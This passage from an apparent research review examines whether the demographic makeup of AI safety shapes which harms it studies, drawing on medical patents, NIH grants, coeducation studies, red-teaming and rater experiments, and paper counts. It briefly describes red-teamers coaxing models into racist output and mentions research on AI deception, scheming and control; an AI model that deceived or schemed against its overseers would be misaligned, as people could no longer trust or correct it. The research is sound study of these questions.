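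The effect is proportionally larger for topics that few men want to study. Suppose 5% of men and 15% of women favour a neglected topic. If the field went from 90% men to 50%, overall support for the topic would rise from 6% to 10%, an increase of two thirds. The narrowing claim is mainly about neglected topics, so a modest difference between the sexes could matter more for that claim than the first example suggests.

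Both examples assume that the women who join would have similar interests to the women already in the field. In the first example, women start at 10% of the field and newcomers make up another 40%. The table shows what happens if the newcomers have different interests.

| New women who favour the topic | Overall support in a balanced field |
|---|---|
| 20% | 36.5% |
| 35%, like the women already there | 42.5% |
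| 50%, like the men | 48.5% |
| 60% | 52.5% |

If the newcomers think like the men, nothing changes, and if they are keener than the men, the topic gains support.

Women who enter a field with nine men for every woman may be unusually like their male colleagues, or may have adapted to them. The women who would join a balanced field could be more like women in general. Adams and Funk found that women who had won seats on Swedish boards in the ordinary competition for directors cared more about power and achievement, cared less about tradition and were more willing to take risks than women who represented the company's workers under employment law. AI safety organisations might likewise find that women hired from machine learning laboratories have different research interests from women hired from law schools.

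The examples also assume that women replace men and the field stays the same size, but it could grow instead. In the first example, 485 people in a field of 900 men and 100 women favour the topic. If 800 women with the same interests as the existing women joined and nobody left, the share who favour the topic would fall from 48.5% to 42.5%, but the number would rise to 765, giving the topic 280 more potential researchers.

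MATS could check whether women new to the field resemble the women who came before them, because it asks applicants about their gender and the research they want to do. If women's interests stayed about the same while their share of applicants rose from 24% to 31%, it would be much safer to assume that newcomers resemble their predecessors, at least for an increase of that size.

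## Does changing who does the work change what gets found?

The demographic makeup of AI safety has changed too little to show what a more balanced field would study, but medicine and universities have changed a great deal. About one in eight American biomedical patents named a woman among the inventors in the late 1970s, and more than a third did by 2010. Between 1960 and 1990, dozens of all-male American universities began to admit women. Researchers have used both changes to study whether research topics change when more women enter a field or university.

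Most of this research shows correlations. If women hold many of the patents on breast cancer treatments, they may have chosen the subject because they are women, or a boom in breast cancer research may have created jobs just as women were entering medicine. To separate these explanations, researchers need a group whose makeup changed for reasons unrelated to the topics it studies, and the study of universities comes closest to that.

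### Women inventors and women's health

In *Female Inventors and Inventions*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2019) examined 441,580 American drug and medical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. They inferred the inventors' sex from their names and used the National Library of Medicine's indexing software to classify each patent by topic. The software attaches a "Female" tag to research on female organs, diseases and bodily processes, and a "Male" tag to the equivalent research on men.

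About 12.8% of patents had the Female tag. Patents with at least one woman on the team were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have it than patents by all-male teams of the same size, in the same year and the same branch of medicine. That is a relative increase of almost 20%. They were also 0.4 points more likely to have the Male tag, so the greater focus on women's health did not mean less focus on men's health.

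The link was stronger when women had more control over the work. A woman listed first on the patent raised the chance of a Female tag by 27%, compared with 14% for women listed further down, and the link was strongest among people who invented alone. It was also stronger in 1976–85 than in later decades, so the few women in a heavily male field then differed from their male colleagues more than later women inventors did. The women now in AI safety may still think like the men around them.

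Koning and colleagues tested whether the link between inventors' sex and what they patented arose only because women had gone into gynaecology while men left it, which would change who did the work but not what the field produced. They compared patents within increasingly narrow disease categories, the narrowest of which separate atrial fibrillation from atrial flutter, and at least two thirds of the link remained. They also tried to account for rising demand for women's treatments, which they measured using patents on surgical instruments, a field few women had entered. This hardly changed the result for drugs. They acknowledged that neither check proves causation.

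The team's later version, published in *Science* in 2021, found that all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health, according to IESE Insight's *Patently underrepresented*. The 20% figure is lower partly because it counts any team with a woman on it. Koning wrote in the Mississippi Free Press that the link was weaker for research papers, at 12%. Koning also estimated that equal representation of men and women among inventors would have led to 6,500 more inventions for women, an increase of 12%, which could matter a great deal to patients. But if the total number of patents had stayed the same, the share focused on women's health would have risen only from about 12.8% to 14.3%.

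The share of patents focused on women's health rose by about four points between the late 1970s and 2010. The 2019 paper attributes nearly half of this rise to the growing number of women, but that estimate wrongly applies a proportional effect to a change in percentage points. The paper's other figures suggest a smaller contribution. The share of patents with a woman on the team rose by 23 points, and those patents were 2.5 points more likely to focus on women's health, which would account for about 0.6 points of the rise (0.23 × 2.5).

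*Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2020) used a different method and found a larger effect. A 10-point rise in women's share of the inventors in a research area led to a 1.2-point rise in the share of patents focused on women, though only where women led the teams. The share of patents from women-led teams rose by about 10 points over the period, which would account for roughly 1.2 points of the four-point increase. By either estimate, most of the increase had some other source, such as men taking more interest in women's health.

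### Race and topic in medical research

The best evidence on race comes from applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019), in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, analysed 157,549 applications for the NIH's standard research grant from 2011 to 2015. Scientists propose their own topics for this grant, so the applications show what they want to study and think they can get money for.

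Software sorted the applications into 150 topics by their wording. Eight topics contained 37.5% of the applications from Black scientists, who tended to propose research on health disparities and on preventing and treating disease. Half of their applications involved human subjects, compared with 32% of those from white scientists. NIH funded 10.7% of Black scientists' applications and 17.7% of white scientists', and differences in topic accounted for over 20% of that gap.

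*Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the first-time applications. Half of those from Black scientists were in 15 topics that contained a quarter of all applications, so Black scientists were about twice as likely as other applicants to choose these topics. That probably overstates the difference a little, because the researchers picked the 15 topics by how many Black scientists had chosen them.

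Such a difference in interests would do little to change what the whole field studies. Black scientists submitted only 2% of all the applications and 3.4% of those on their 15 favoured topics, so other people proposed nearly all the research even there. Suppose that Black scientists had instead submitted 12% of applications, which is about their share of the American population, and that everyone's preferences had stayed the same. The 15 topics would then have received

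0.12 × 50% + 0.88 × 25% = 28%

of all applications, up from 25%. These topics are broad, however, and the effect on a narrower question within one of them could be much larger.

Funders also affect which of these proposals become research. Lauer and colleagues found that reviewers rated the 15 topics about as highly as others. The topics were funded less often mainly because they tended to go to NIH institutes whose budgets covered a smaller share of applications, and having more Black applicants would not have changed those budgets. The institute for minority health, where Black scientists submitted 15% of applications, funded 6.2% of them, while the National Eye Institute funded 15.5%.

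In *Intersectional inequalities in science* (2022), Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues looked at published papers instead. They started with 5.4 million articles from 2008 to 2019 by American first authors and used software to identify topics in health, the social sciences and the humanities. They inferred sex from first names and race from surnames. If 70% of Americans with a certain surname were Black, for example, they counted an author with that name as 0.7 of a Black author.

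Black and Latino authors were overrepresented in research on racial discrimination, and women in research on gender-based violence, families, nursing and pregnancy. Kozlowski and colleagues then estimated what scientists would have published over 40 years if their demographic makeup had matched that of the American population in 2010. They estimated that there would have been 29% more articles on public health, 26% more on gender-based violence, 25% more on gynaecology, 20% more on immigrants and minorities, and 18% more on mental health.

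They rightly call this scenario "coarse". It assumes that the additional authors would have had the same interests as existing authors of the same sex and race, and that someone would have paid for their research. The NIH figures make the second assumption doubtful. On the other hand, Black and white Americans share many surnames, so the method probably understates some real differences between their interests.

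### When universities admitted women

Truffa and Wong (2025), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, studied 76 all-male American universities that began admitting women between 1960 and 1990. The universities did so in different years, so Truffa and Wong could compare changes at those that had just admitted women with changes at those that were still all-male. Anything that affected all the universities at once, such as the women's movement, should largely cancel out.

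The method would fail if professors who were becoming interested in women's lives had also persuaded their universities to admit women. Truffa and Wong argue that this is unlikely, because administrators admitted women for financial reasons. Good applicants no longer wanted to go to all-male universities. They quote the historian Nancy Malkiel, who writes that the change did not come from "a high-minded moral commitment" to educating women.

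Truffa and Wong counted a paper as gender-related if its title or abstract contained a word such as "female", "woman" or "mother". Three to six years after a university first admitted women, its researchers were publishing 44% more of these papers, after adjusting for their total output. Gender-related papers had made up about 3% of research in the relevant fields, so a 44% increase would bring them to a little over 4%.

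The change in the share of women on the faculty explained only 6% of the increase in gender-related papers. Researchers who were already at the university, most of them men, published 57% more of these papers a year than before.

Contact with women seems to have changed what these men studied. The 22 universities with usable course catalogues began offering more courses on gender, and researchers wrote more papers with female co-authors. In psychology, where students often take part in experiments, the increase in gender-related research came mainly from experiments. Psychologists whose volunteers now included women could compare the sexes without becoming more interested in gender. Research assistants checked a sample of the gender-related papers and found that 29% reported differences between the sexes, often in research on another subject, while 66% were about gender itself.

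Truffa and Wong's study is the best evidence that demographic makeup can affect what a field studies, and it supports an unusual version of the narrowing claim. The main change was in who the researchers taught and worked with, and most of the effect came through people who were already there. The study provides little evidence about computer science, which Truffa and Wong left out of their main analysis because its papers rarely concern gender. Their results held when they included every field, but that doesn't show an effect within computer science.

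### Who works on which AI topics?

Within AI, researchers have mostly compared how many women work in each subfield. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, did this for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Tint used a search engine's ranking to find 50 leading authors for each of 15 keywords. Three concerned fairness ("bias", "fairness" and "ethics"), and the other 12 were technical subjects such as machine translation. Tint identified the authors' gender from the pronouns in biographies, a method from a 2019 study by Stathoulopoulos and Mateos-Garcia.

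| | Fairness keywords (150 authors) | Other keywords (600 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 34% | 18% |
| Based in North America | 48% | 40% |
| Based in Asia | 10% | 27% |

The difference in the share of women is too large to be due to sampling chance, though men still made up about two thirds of the leading fairness authors. Researchers based in Asia were much scarcer in fairness research than elsewhere, which is some evidence against blaming whiteness for the neglect of discrimination. But they may have been writing about bias under other names, and Tint recorded where authors worked, not their race.

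Tint offers several explanations for the higher share of women in fairness research. People who have suffered from discrimination may choose to study it, and the narrowing claim requires this explanation. Fairness research may also be more welcoming to women or offer students more female role models. Data from one point in time can't show whether the women or the topic came first. None of the keywords concerned AI safety, so the nearest equivalent for that field is surveys of interests, such as the one in which MATS found that female applicants leaned towards governance.

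Personal stake can't explain every difference between subfields. *Voices of Her* (2023) examined the Google Scholar profiles of AI researchers and found that women made up 18% overall, 27% in language processing and 13% in robotics. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) found especially few women as first authors on papers about machine translation and parsing (working out the grammar of sentences). Women and men have the same personal stake in parsing. If women are scarce there because of their training or the advice they received, the same could be true of other topics, including AI threats.

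The differences are also easy to exaggerate. *Gender-Specific Patterns in the Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem* (2021) found that, in research from 2000 to 2019, men and women both tended to work across a wide range of AI subjects.

### What red-teamers look for

Researchers can run experiments on the people who test AI systems, but hardly on a whole field. Developers use two kinds of testers to find harmful outputs. Red-teamers try to provoke a model into breaking a rule, for example by coaxing it into racist remarks. Raters (also called annotators) then read the conversation and judge whether the model broke the rule. Developers can use these judgments to decide whether a model is safe enough and to train it to behave better. The testers' demographic makeup could affect both what red-teamers think of trying and what raters recognise as harmful.

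*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports that most red-teamers in earlier projects were white and that men often outnumbered women. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that people left to choose their own attacks keep choosing familiar ones. Their method, also called STAR, gives each red-teamer randomly assembled instructions that specify which rule to try to make the model break and how hard to push. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also name a group to target, defined by race, sex or both. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers used this method in 8,360 conversations with a model.

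Weidinger and colleagues then combined some of these conversations with others from two earlier red-teaming projects and some that ordinary users had reported, and used software to sort them all into 20 themes. Three of the themes concerned bias, racism or hatred of particular groups.

| Source of conversations | Share about bias, racism or group hatred |
|---|---|
| STAR | 51% |
| Anthropic's earlier red-teaming | 15% |
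| Red-teaming at DEF CON, a hacker conference | 7% |
| Conversations reported by users | 6% |

People predictably found more racism when they had instructions to look for it, and the projects also differed in their aims and models. But the size of the gap suggests that a manager can direct testers of any background towards a neglected harm. The manager has to think of the harm first, so the makeup of the people who write the instructions may matter more than the makeup of the testers.

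### Whose judgment counts as a harm?

STAR also tested whether raters' identities affected their judgments. When a red-teamer had tried to make the model attack Black women, for instance, the raters were normally Black women. For comparison, the researchers gave some of these conversations to raters outside the targeted group. Group members alone rated 59% of the conversations, outsiders alone rated 24%, and both rated the rest.

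Raters from the targeted group gave more sensitive ratings. This is fairly direct evidence that identity affects what people flag, although it covers only hate speech and stereotypes about the rater's own group. Sensitive ratings aren't always accurate, but Weidinger and colleagues argue that members of a group have the best claim to judge what offends it. They treated this knowledge as expertise and, for the same reason, gave conversations about medicine to medical professionals.

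*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows how much people disagree about safety in general. The researchers recruited 123 Americans, with similar numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white raters, to rate the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. They kept the ratings of the 104 who seemed to have worked carefully. Each rater answered 16 questions about every conversation, on topics such as bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made their rating "unsafe". Overall, 33% of the ratings were "unsafe", 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

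People within each racial group disagreed. White raters agreed with one another most on two measures and Latino raters on a third, while multiracial raters agreed least on the first two. Some groups were small, with only 25 white and 13 multiracial raters. Aroyo and colleagues concluded that some demographic characteristics influenced judgments more than others and that diverse groups of raters disagreed more. However, they did not report how much race or sex shifted the ratings overall, so their results can't show whether raters differed more between groups than within them. They also cite Goyal and others, who found that African American and LGBTQ raters differed significantly from other people in what they considered toxic.

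The largest difference Aroyo and colleagues quantified was between the public and the company's own safety experts. The experts disagreed with most public raters on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts judged the conversation unsafe and most raters judged it safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the underrating claim were true, although these experts had written the rating guidelines and may have applied them more strictly.

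### How developers count the votes

Most rating tasks use only three to five people per conversation, so the rule for combining their answers can matter as much as who they are. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of Black raters and 30% of other raters would flag a chatbot's reply that contains a slur. The groups differ a lot, but 40% of Black raters still wouldn't flag it. The table shows the chance that a panel of three would flag the reply under two rules.

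| Panel of three | Two of three must flag it | One flag is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No Black raters | 22% | 66% |
| One Black rater | 34% | 80% |
| Three Black raters | 65% | 94% |

If two flags are needed, adding one Black rater helps only modestly, because the other two raters can outvote that person. Letting a single flag count raises the chance of catching the slur to 66% even with no Black raters, about as much as replacing the whole panel would, but it would also cause more false alarms. STAR's method falls between these two rules. When two raters differ widely, a third reads their reasons before giving a rating, and the researchers keep all three judgments.

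Newer data could help separate identity from values. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk et al., 2024) links 1,500 people's ratings of chatbots to their detailed profiles, and includes British and American samples that match the census. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which used the data to study personalized chatbots, participants came from 75 countries and first wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI to behave. Researchers could check whether these wishes predict people's ratings better than sex or race does. However, participants scored replies from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that they thought a reply was harmful.

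### From medicine to AI

These findings probably apply best to AI threats that affect some groups more than others. IESE Insight describes the entrepreneur Surbhi Sarna, who invented a tool for detecting ovarian cancer after her own cancer scare. Experiencing biased software can motivate a researcher in the same way, and the audit of facial analysis software led by a Black woman may be an example. Software that makes fake sexual images of women also resembles the medical cases.

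An AI system that escaped human control and harmed everyone would give women and men, or Black and white researchers, about the same personal reason to study that threat. The research on medicine gives little reason to expect a more diverse field to study it more or less. Work on loss of control could still shrink if projects on discrimination took money or staff from it. In medicine, more work on women's health didn't mean less on men's. That may not hold in AI safety, because the number of patents could grow, whereas AI safety programmes have few mentors and limited places.

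Recruiting more junior women might at first do little to change which threats get studied. Koning and colleagues' 2020 paper found an effect only in teams led by women, and the mentors in one MATS programme were nearly all men. If AI resembles medicine in this respect, researchers' topics will depend more on who supervises them than on who enters the field.

Contact with other groups might change research topics faster, since the professors in Truffa and Wong's study changed theirs within a few years. AI researchers who worked closely with people affected by lending or policing software might do the same, whatever their backgrounds. But professors usually choose their research topics, and staff at an AI company may have to avoid subjects that embarrass it. Professors also met their students every week, while most AI researchers never meet the people their systems harm.

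If gender balance affected AI research as strongly as Koning estimates it affected medical research, having equal numbers of men and women would increase work on threats that mainly affect women by about 12%. A topic that made up 10% of the field's research would grow to about 11%. Critics such as Crawford describe much more serious neglect, so the shortage of women could explain only a small part of it.

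However, an average can obscure how much the first discovery of a problem matters. Once one researcher has shown that a product fails for a certain group, anyone can repeat the test on other products. A few people who notice what their colleagues overlook could therefore have a disproportionately large effect on the field's priorities.

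## What does published research on AI risk cover, and what does it leave out?

Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers by topic. They found that AI safety papers almost never mention race, as critics of the field would expect, but also contain little about the catastrophes that those critics say preoccupy it.

The papers came from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four conferences on machine learning supplied 76.5% of them, three on language processing 21.1%, and three on ethics and society only 2.5%.

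### How the sorting worked

Silva and Oduro used a cheap language model to sort each paper into one of four classes by its title and abstract: safety, ethics, reliability, or general machine learning. They instructed it to pick safety or ethics when the class was unclear, because a later stage could remove a paper kept by mistake but couldn't recover one wrongly dropped. This stage kept 8,374 papers.

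A second model, with a much longer set of instructions, then rated how central safety or ethics was to each of these papers. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers where it was a minor topic, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, about 9% of the total. The second model also recorded each paper's main topic, its methods, whether the abstract mentioned harm to people or social groups, and how it treated race.

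The number of safety papers accepted at the conferences grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers grew from 318 (about 4.6%) to 1,213 (6.0%), so safety narrowly overtook ethics. There is little sign that safety crowded ethics out, because ethics' share also rose. Ethics papers focused on race increased from 17 to 69, also faster than the conferences grew.

The two fields' abstracts nevertheless look very different:

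| | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or groups | 11% | 78% |
| Mention race | 8 papers | 442 papers |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |
| Study people directly | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Six of the eight safety papers that mention race do so only because race is a label in a dataset. One of the other two presents a method for interpreting image generators and applies it to bias. The other draws on Indigenous ideas about knowledge to discuss the control of highly capable AI.

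Silva and Oduro, whose argument draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, see these results as confirming it. In their view, severity doesn't decide whether researchers call a harm a catastrophe or a bias; what decides it is "whose harm is at stake". (They also trace the field's ideas back to eugenics, which a count of abstracts can't test.)

### How much follows from the definitions?

Under Silva and Oduro's instructions, papers on social bias in language models counted as ethics unless they treated bias mainly as a safety problem, for example by testing a model's guardrails. To limit the effect of this rule on their results, Silva and Oduro also used three measures that they described as independent of the classes: how often safety papers mention race, which words abstracts use for racial harm, and where papers focused on race appear.

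How often safety papers mention race depends partly on how the model sorted papers into safety and ethics. If it classified a safety researcher's paper on racial bias as ethics, the paper would be missing from the safety count, and the measure would understate how much safety researchers study race.

The vocabulary measure is better, but it doesn't show much about neglect. Of the 254 papers focused on race, only three described the racial harm in safety terms. "Bias" and "discrimination" are the ordinary words for treating people worse because of their race, so most authors would probably use them whatever they thought of AI safety. The papers on safety measures that cause harm are more interesting. Several found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models better behaved, worked badly for speakers of African American English. These papers still presented the problem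 as one of ethics, so a safety researcher searching for work on the side effects of safety training could easily have missed them.

The strongest of the three measures is where the papers appeared. Papers focused on race made up about one in 12 at the ethics conferences, one in 170 at the language conferences and one in 1,800 at the large machine learning conferences, where most safety research appears.

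The contrast between 11% for safety and 78% for ethics in the table also needs careful interpretation. Ethics research is by definition about harm to people and groups, so most of its abstracts would mention it. Silva and Oduro also told the model not to count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so an abstract warning only that AI might kill everyone would not have counted. That seems odd for a measure of concern about people. The safety figure also varies greatly by topic. Only 2% of interpretability abstracts mentioned harm to people or groups, compared with 22% for red-teaming and 46% for outside audits.

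### Did the models label the papers correctly?

Silva and Oduro used a model from a different company to repeat both stages on samples of the papers. In the first stage, the two models made the same decision about whether to keep a paper 98% of the time. They agreed on whether the abstract named Black communities for almost every paper, and on whether it mentioned harm to people for 85% of papers.

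They also agreed on 85% when judging whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep a paper, but that figure is less impressive than it looks. Most papers passed this test, so two models would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa for this label was 0.46, which implies that the models would have agreed on about 72% of papers by chance. Their agreement beyond chance was a little under half of the maximum possible. Kappa was 0.91 for naming Black communities and 0.70 for mentioning harm, so the race findings are more reliable than the exact totals for safety and ethics.

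One of the two researchers then reviewed the 131 labels on which the models disagreed and agreed with the original model on 96. A second person might have judged some of them differently, and nobody checked for errors that both models made. The models also missed abstracts that referred to Black people indirectly, such as one about "dark-skinned patients", so 77 is a minimum. Because the models read only titles and abstracts, they would label a safety paper as not mentioning race if its tests for racial bias appeared only in the main text.

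The choice of definition matters much more than these errors. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller sorted papers from many of the same conferences using a broader definition of safety, which includes making ordinary models more robust. Silva and Oduro matched the two datasets and found that their own classification put 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers in ethics, but only 27% of the safety papers in safety. Researchers seem to agree fairly well on what AI ethics is but hardly at all on what AI safety is, so the claim that safety overtook ethics in 2025 holds only when safety is defined narrowly.

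### Where is the research on catastrophe?

Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming (422) and training models to behave as intended (398). The topics closest to the field's public warnings account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Silva and Oduro counted 14 on deception and scheming (pretending to cooperate while pursuing another goal), 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on control (keeping a model safe to use even if it is trying to cause harm), and one on biological weapons and similar risks.

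Silva and Oduro call this surprising, and it doesn't fit their interpretation well. If safety researchers were preoccupied with catastrophes that would affect people like themselves, we would expect them to have written many papers about them, but the same conferences accepted nine times as many papers focused on race.

The figure of 28 papers is a low estimate, though, because the model gave each paper only one main topic. A paper that looked for signs of deception in an AI system's internal workings would probably count as interpretability. Adding the papers on monitoring, on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, on deliberately building misaligned models to study, and on the theory of how agents behave brings the total to 199, or 9%. Concern about misaligned AI also motivates some of the work on training and red-teaming. A researcher who believes that a misaligned AI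 could end civilisation may study how often a chatbot refuses requests because refusals can be measured.

Much of the missing work probably appeared elsewhere. Silva and Oduro left out preprints, journals, workshops, company reports and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which probably include many tests of dangerous capabilities. They say the AI safety community grew up mainly outside universities, and they cite a 2024 preprint on testing models for dangerous capabilities and reports that Anthropic and METR published themselves. Researchers at companies and non-profits don't need conference papers to get promoted, and some of what they learn about weapons is too sensitive to publish.

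This explanation is plausible, but someone would have to count those preprints and reports to show how much work they contain. The count also missed research on race, including two well-known studies of harm to Black people, one on a health-care algorithm and one on language models' bias against African American English, because they appeared in *Science* and *Nature*.

Conference papers are therefore a good guide to what academic AI researchers study, but they show little of what the safety teams at OpenAI or Anthropic work on. The count also stops in 2025.

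### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Safety researchers rarely work with people who study discrimination, according to Roytburg and Miller. Doing so might lead them to take up new topics, as contact with new colleagues seems to have done for researchers at universities that admitted women.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences. They searched for 114 keywords typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper from 0 to 1 by the proportion of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. Each author's score combined the scores of their papers.

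They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. In this network, 83.1% of links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised this share to 85.8%, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7%, so a small group of well-connected authors provides much of the connection between the two fields. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics authors.

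The divide is probably real, but this method exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller labeled authors based on their papers, and co-authors share papers. Two people who wrote the same two safety papers and nothing else would both be labeled safety authors, and their link would count as evidence that safety authors tend to work with each other. Roytburg and Miller checked their result against networks with shuffled labels, but shuffling breaks the connection between sharing papers and sharing a label, so the check can't measure how much that connection exaggerates the divide.

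About half of the authors in the network (51%) also had mixed scores because they had used keywords from both lists. Safety authors had 73.5% of their links within their own group, and ethics authors had 68.2%. These figures fit the overall 83.1% if the calculation used only two groups, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left the mixed authors out of it or assigned each of them to a side. The field is less divided than the 83.1% figure implies, because half of its regular authors use both vocabularies.

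The network data don't include anyone's sex or race, so they can't show whether the divide follows either one.

### Which risks make a company act?

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which say what they will do if a model becomes dangerous enough. A framework sets thresholds, such as a model being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger safeguards or a delay once a model crosses them. Silva and Oduro, who drew on reviews of these documents, report that the frameworks largely agree on three dangers:

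- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control

Most safety frameworks from AI companies contain no threshold for discrimination. If a company found that its model treated Black applicants for jobs or housing worse than white ones, the framework would usually not require the company to do anything.

Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's framework covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

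NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks show that such documents can cover discrimination. The other companies could, for instance, set a limit on how much worse a model may perform for one group than another. A defender of those companies could say that thresholds suit dangers that don't exist yet, whereas weak models already discriminate, and that companies can deal with discrimination through other policies. This is a fair point about the form of the rules, but it doesn't prevent a company from setting such a limit.

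There is no evidence that NVIDIA and Cohere included discrimination because their staff are more diverse. Their customers may be a more likely reason, since both companies sell largely to other businesses, and a bank or an employer that buys an AI system can be sued for discrimination.

Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks determine which tests people build and therefore which research gets funded and published. Their own count doesn't support this well for conferences. Almost every framework covers biological weapons, but the conferences published only one paper on them in six years.

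### Do the papers match what experts fear?

One way to judge which AI risks researchers neglect is to compare the published papers with a ranking of AI's dangers. The most detailed ranking is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts on AI risk between September and November 2025. The survey ran for three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

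The experts rated 24 risks, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they estimated the probability of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The five risks they rated most severe if companies and governments carried on as usual were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. Discrimination was not among them, but the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if companies and governments made a reasonable effort to prevent it.

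The table compares some of the experts' estimates with the closest topics in Silva and Oduro's count, though the matches are rough. The experts made these estimates assuming reasonable effort.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Closest topic | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | Dangerous-capability tests | 11 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | Biorisk | 1 |
| Environmental harm | 12% | Environmental and societal impact | 33 |
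| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | Labour and data work | 58 |
| Concentration of power | 11% | No close match | – |
| Misalignment | 9% | Alignment training, supervision of AI, deception and control | 527 |
| Discrimination | At least 5% | Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 |

Discrimination is by far the largest topic in the table, so the conferences don't neglect it relative to these experts' fears. But most fairness research is not about race. Even if every ethics paper focused on race belonged to this category, they would make up only 14% of it, and more than half of all the papers focused on race refer only to "racial or ethnic minorities" without saying which ones. A researcher can write about fairness between "group A" and "group B" without learning anything about either, and critics have more reason to complain about this than about the number of papers.

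The table also shows gaps that neither side's account explains. Few papers deal with the environment or jobs, which are present-day problems that affect people who have no part in building AI. Few deal with weapons, which could kill anybody. If the makeup of the field caused all these gaps, it would have to make researchers overlook both dangers they face themselves and dangers they don't. A simpler explanation is that machine learning conferences favour problems that a researcher can turn into a dataset and a score. That format suits fairness between groups but not the concentration of power.

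Severity is also a poor measure of how much research a danger needs, because some severe dangers may be hard to study and others may need laws more than research. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which risks would be easiest to reduce. They warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists may overrate the dangers in their own area. Their scale also treats a million deaths and a $100 billion loss as equally catastrophic, which many people would dispute.

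The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI systems causing harm, lists 193 incidents of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation and 115 of unfair discrimination, but none of the 39 topics in Silva and Oduro's lists is about fraud. Reported incidents are a crude measure, since fraud is easy to notice and a person rejected by hiring software may never learn why. Still, fraud seems to be a common harm that neither safety nor ethics researchers have focused on.

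### Would different experts have ranked the risks differently?

The experts in the Delphi study were 68% men and 26% women, and 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Only 17 were from Asia and two from Africa. Nine worked at leading AI companies, too few for the ranking to be good evidence about developers.

Comparing the women's rankings with the men's would directly test the first step in the critics' argument, but Saeri and colleagues don't report that comparison or one between regions. MIT's public website for the results, *AI Priority Risk View*, sorts them by risk and scenario but not by who gave the ratings. The team has posted its data online, so anyone could make either comparison if the files link each expert's answers to their sex and region.

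Comparing women's and men's answers would work only for some questions. As few as 34 experts rated some risks, and a group that size would typically include about nine women. A better choice would be the question that asked all the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, followed by the concentration of power, with 24%. With 71 women and 184 men, a difference of about 12 percentage points on one of these risks would be distinguishable from chance. Smaller differences would be hard to detect, and comparisons with Asian or African experts would be close to worthless.

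### Can counts of papers explain the gaps?

None of these studies links the topics researchers cover to the researchers' demographics. A field of white men who ignored racism because it didn't affect them would produce very few safety papers on race. A diverse field would also produce very few if its members had all been trained to work on model internals, or if they left the subject to colleagues in ethics.

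Changes over time are a little more informative. Safety's share of papers grew 13-fold in five years. Within safety, interpretability and related work fell from 56% of papers to 33%, while work on attacking and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Women's share of AI researchers hardly changed in this period. The arrival of chatbots that millions of people were trying to misuse easily explains these large shifts, which a nearly constant demographic makeup can't.

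But a constant demographic makeup could explain why the share of safety abstracts that mentioned harm to people barely changed. It was 10.6% in 2020–22 and 11.3% in 2023–25, even though thousands of new authors had joined the field. The newcomers may have resembled their predecessors in sex and race, or they may have had the same training and submitted to the same reviewers.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to ask the people who wrote a sample of these papers about their sex, race, training and funding, and when they took up their topic. Guessing sex and race from names would take less work but be less reliable, and it wouldn't reveal whether someone chose their topic freely or a supervisor assigned it.

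## Which AI harms were noticed late, and was the makeup of the field the reason?

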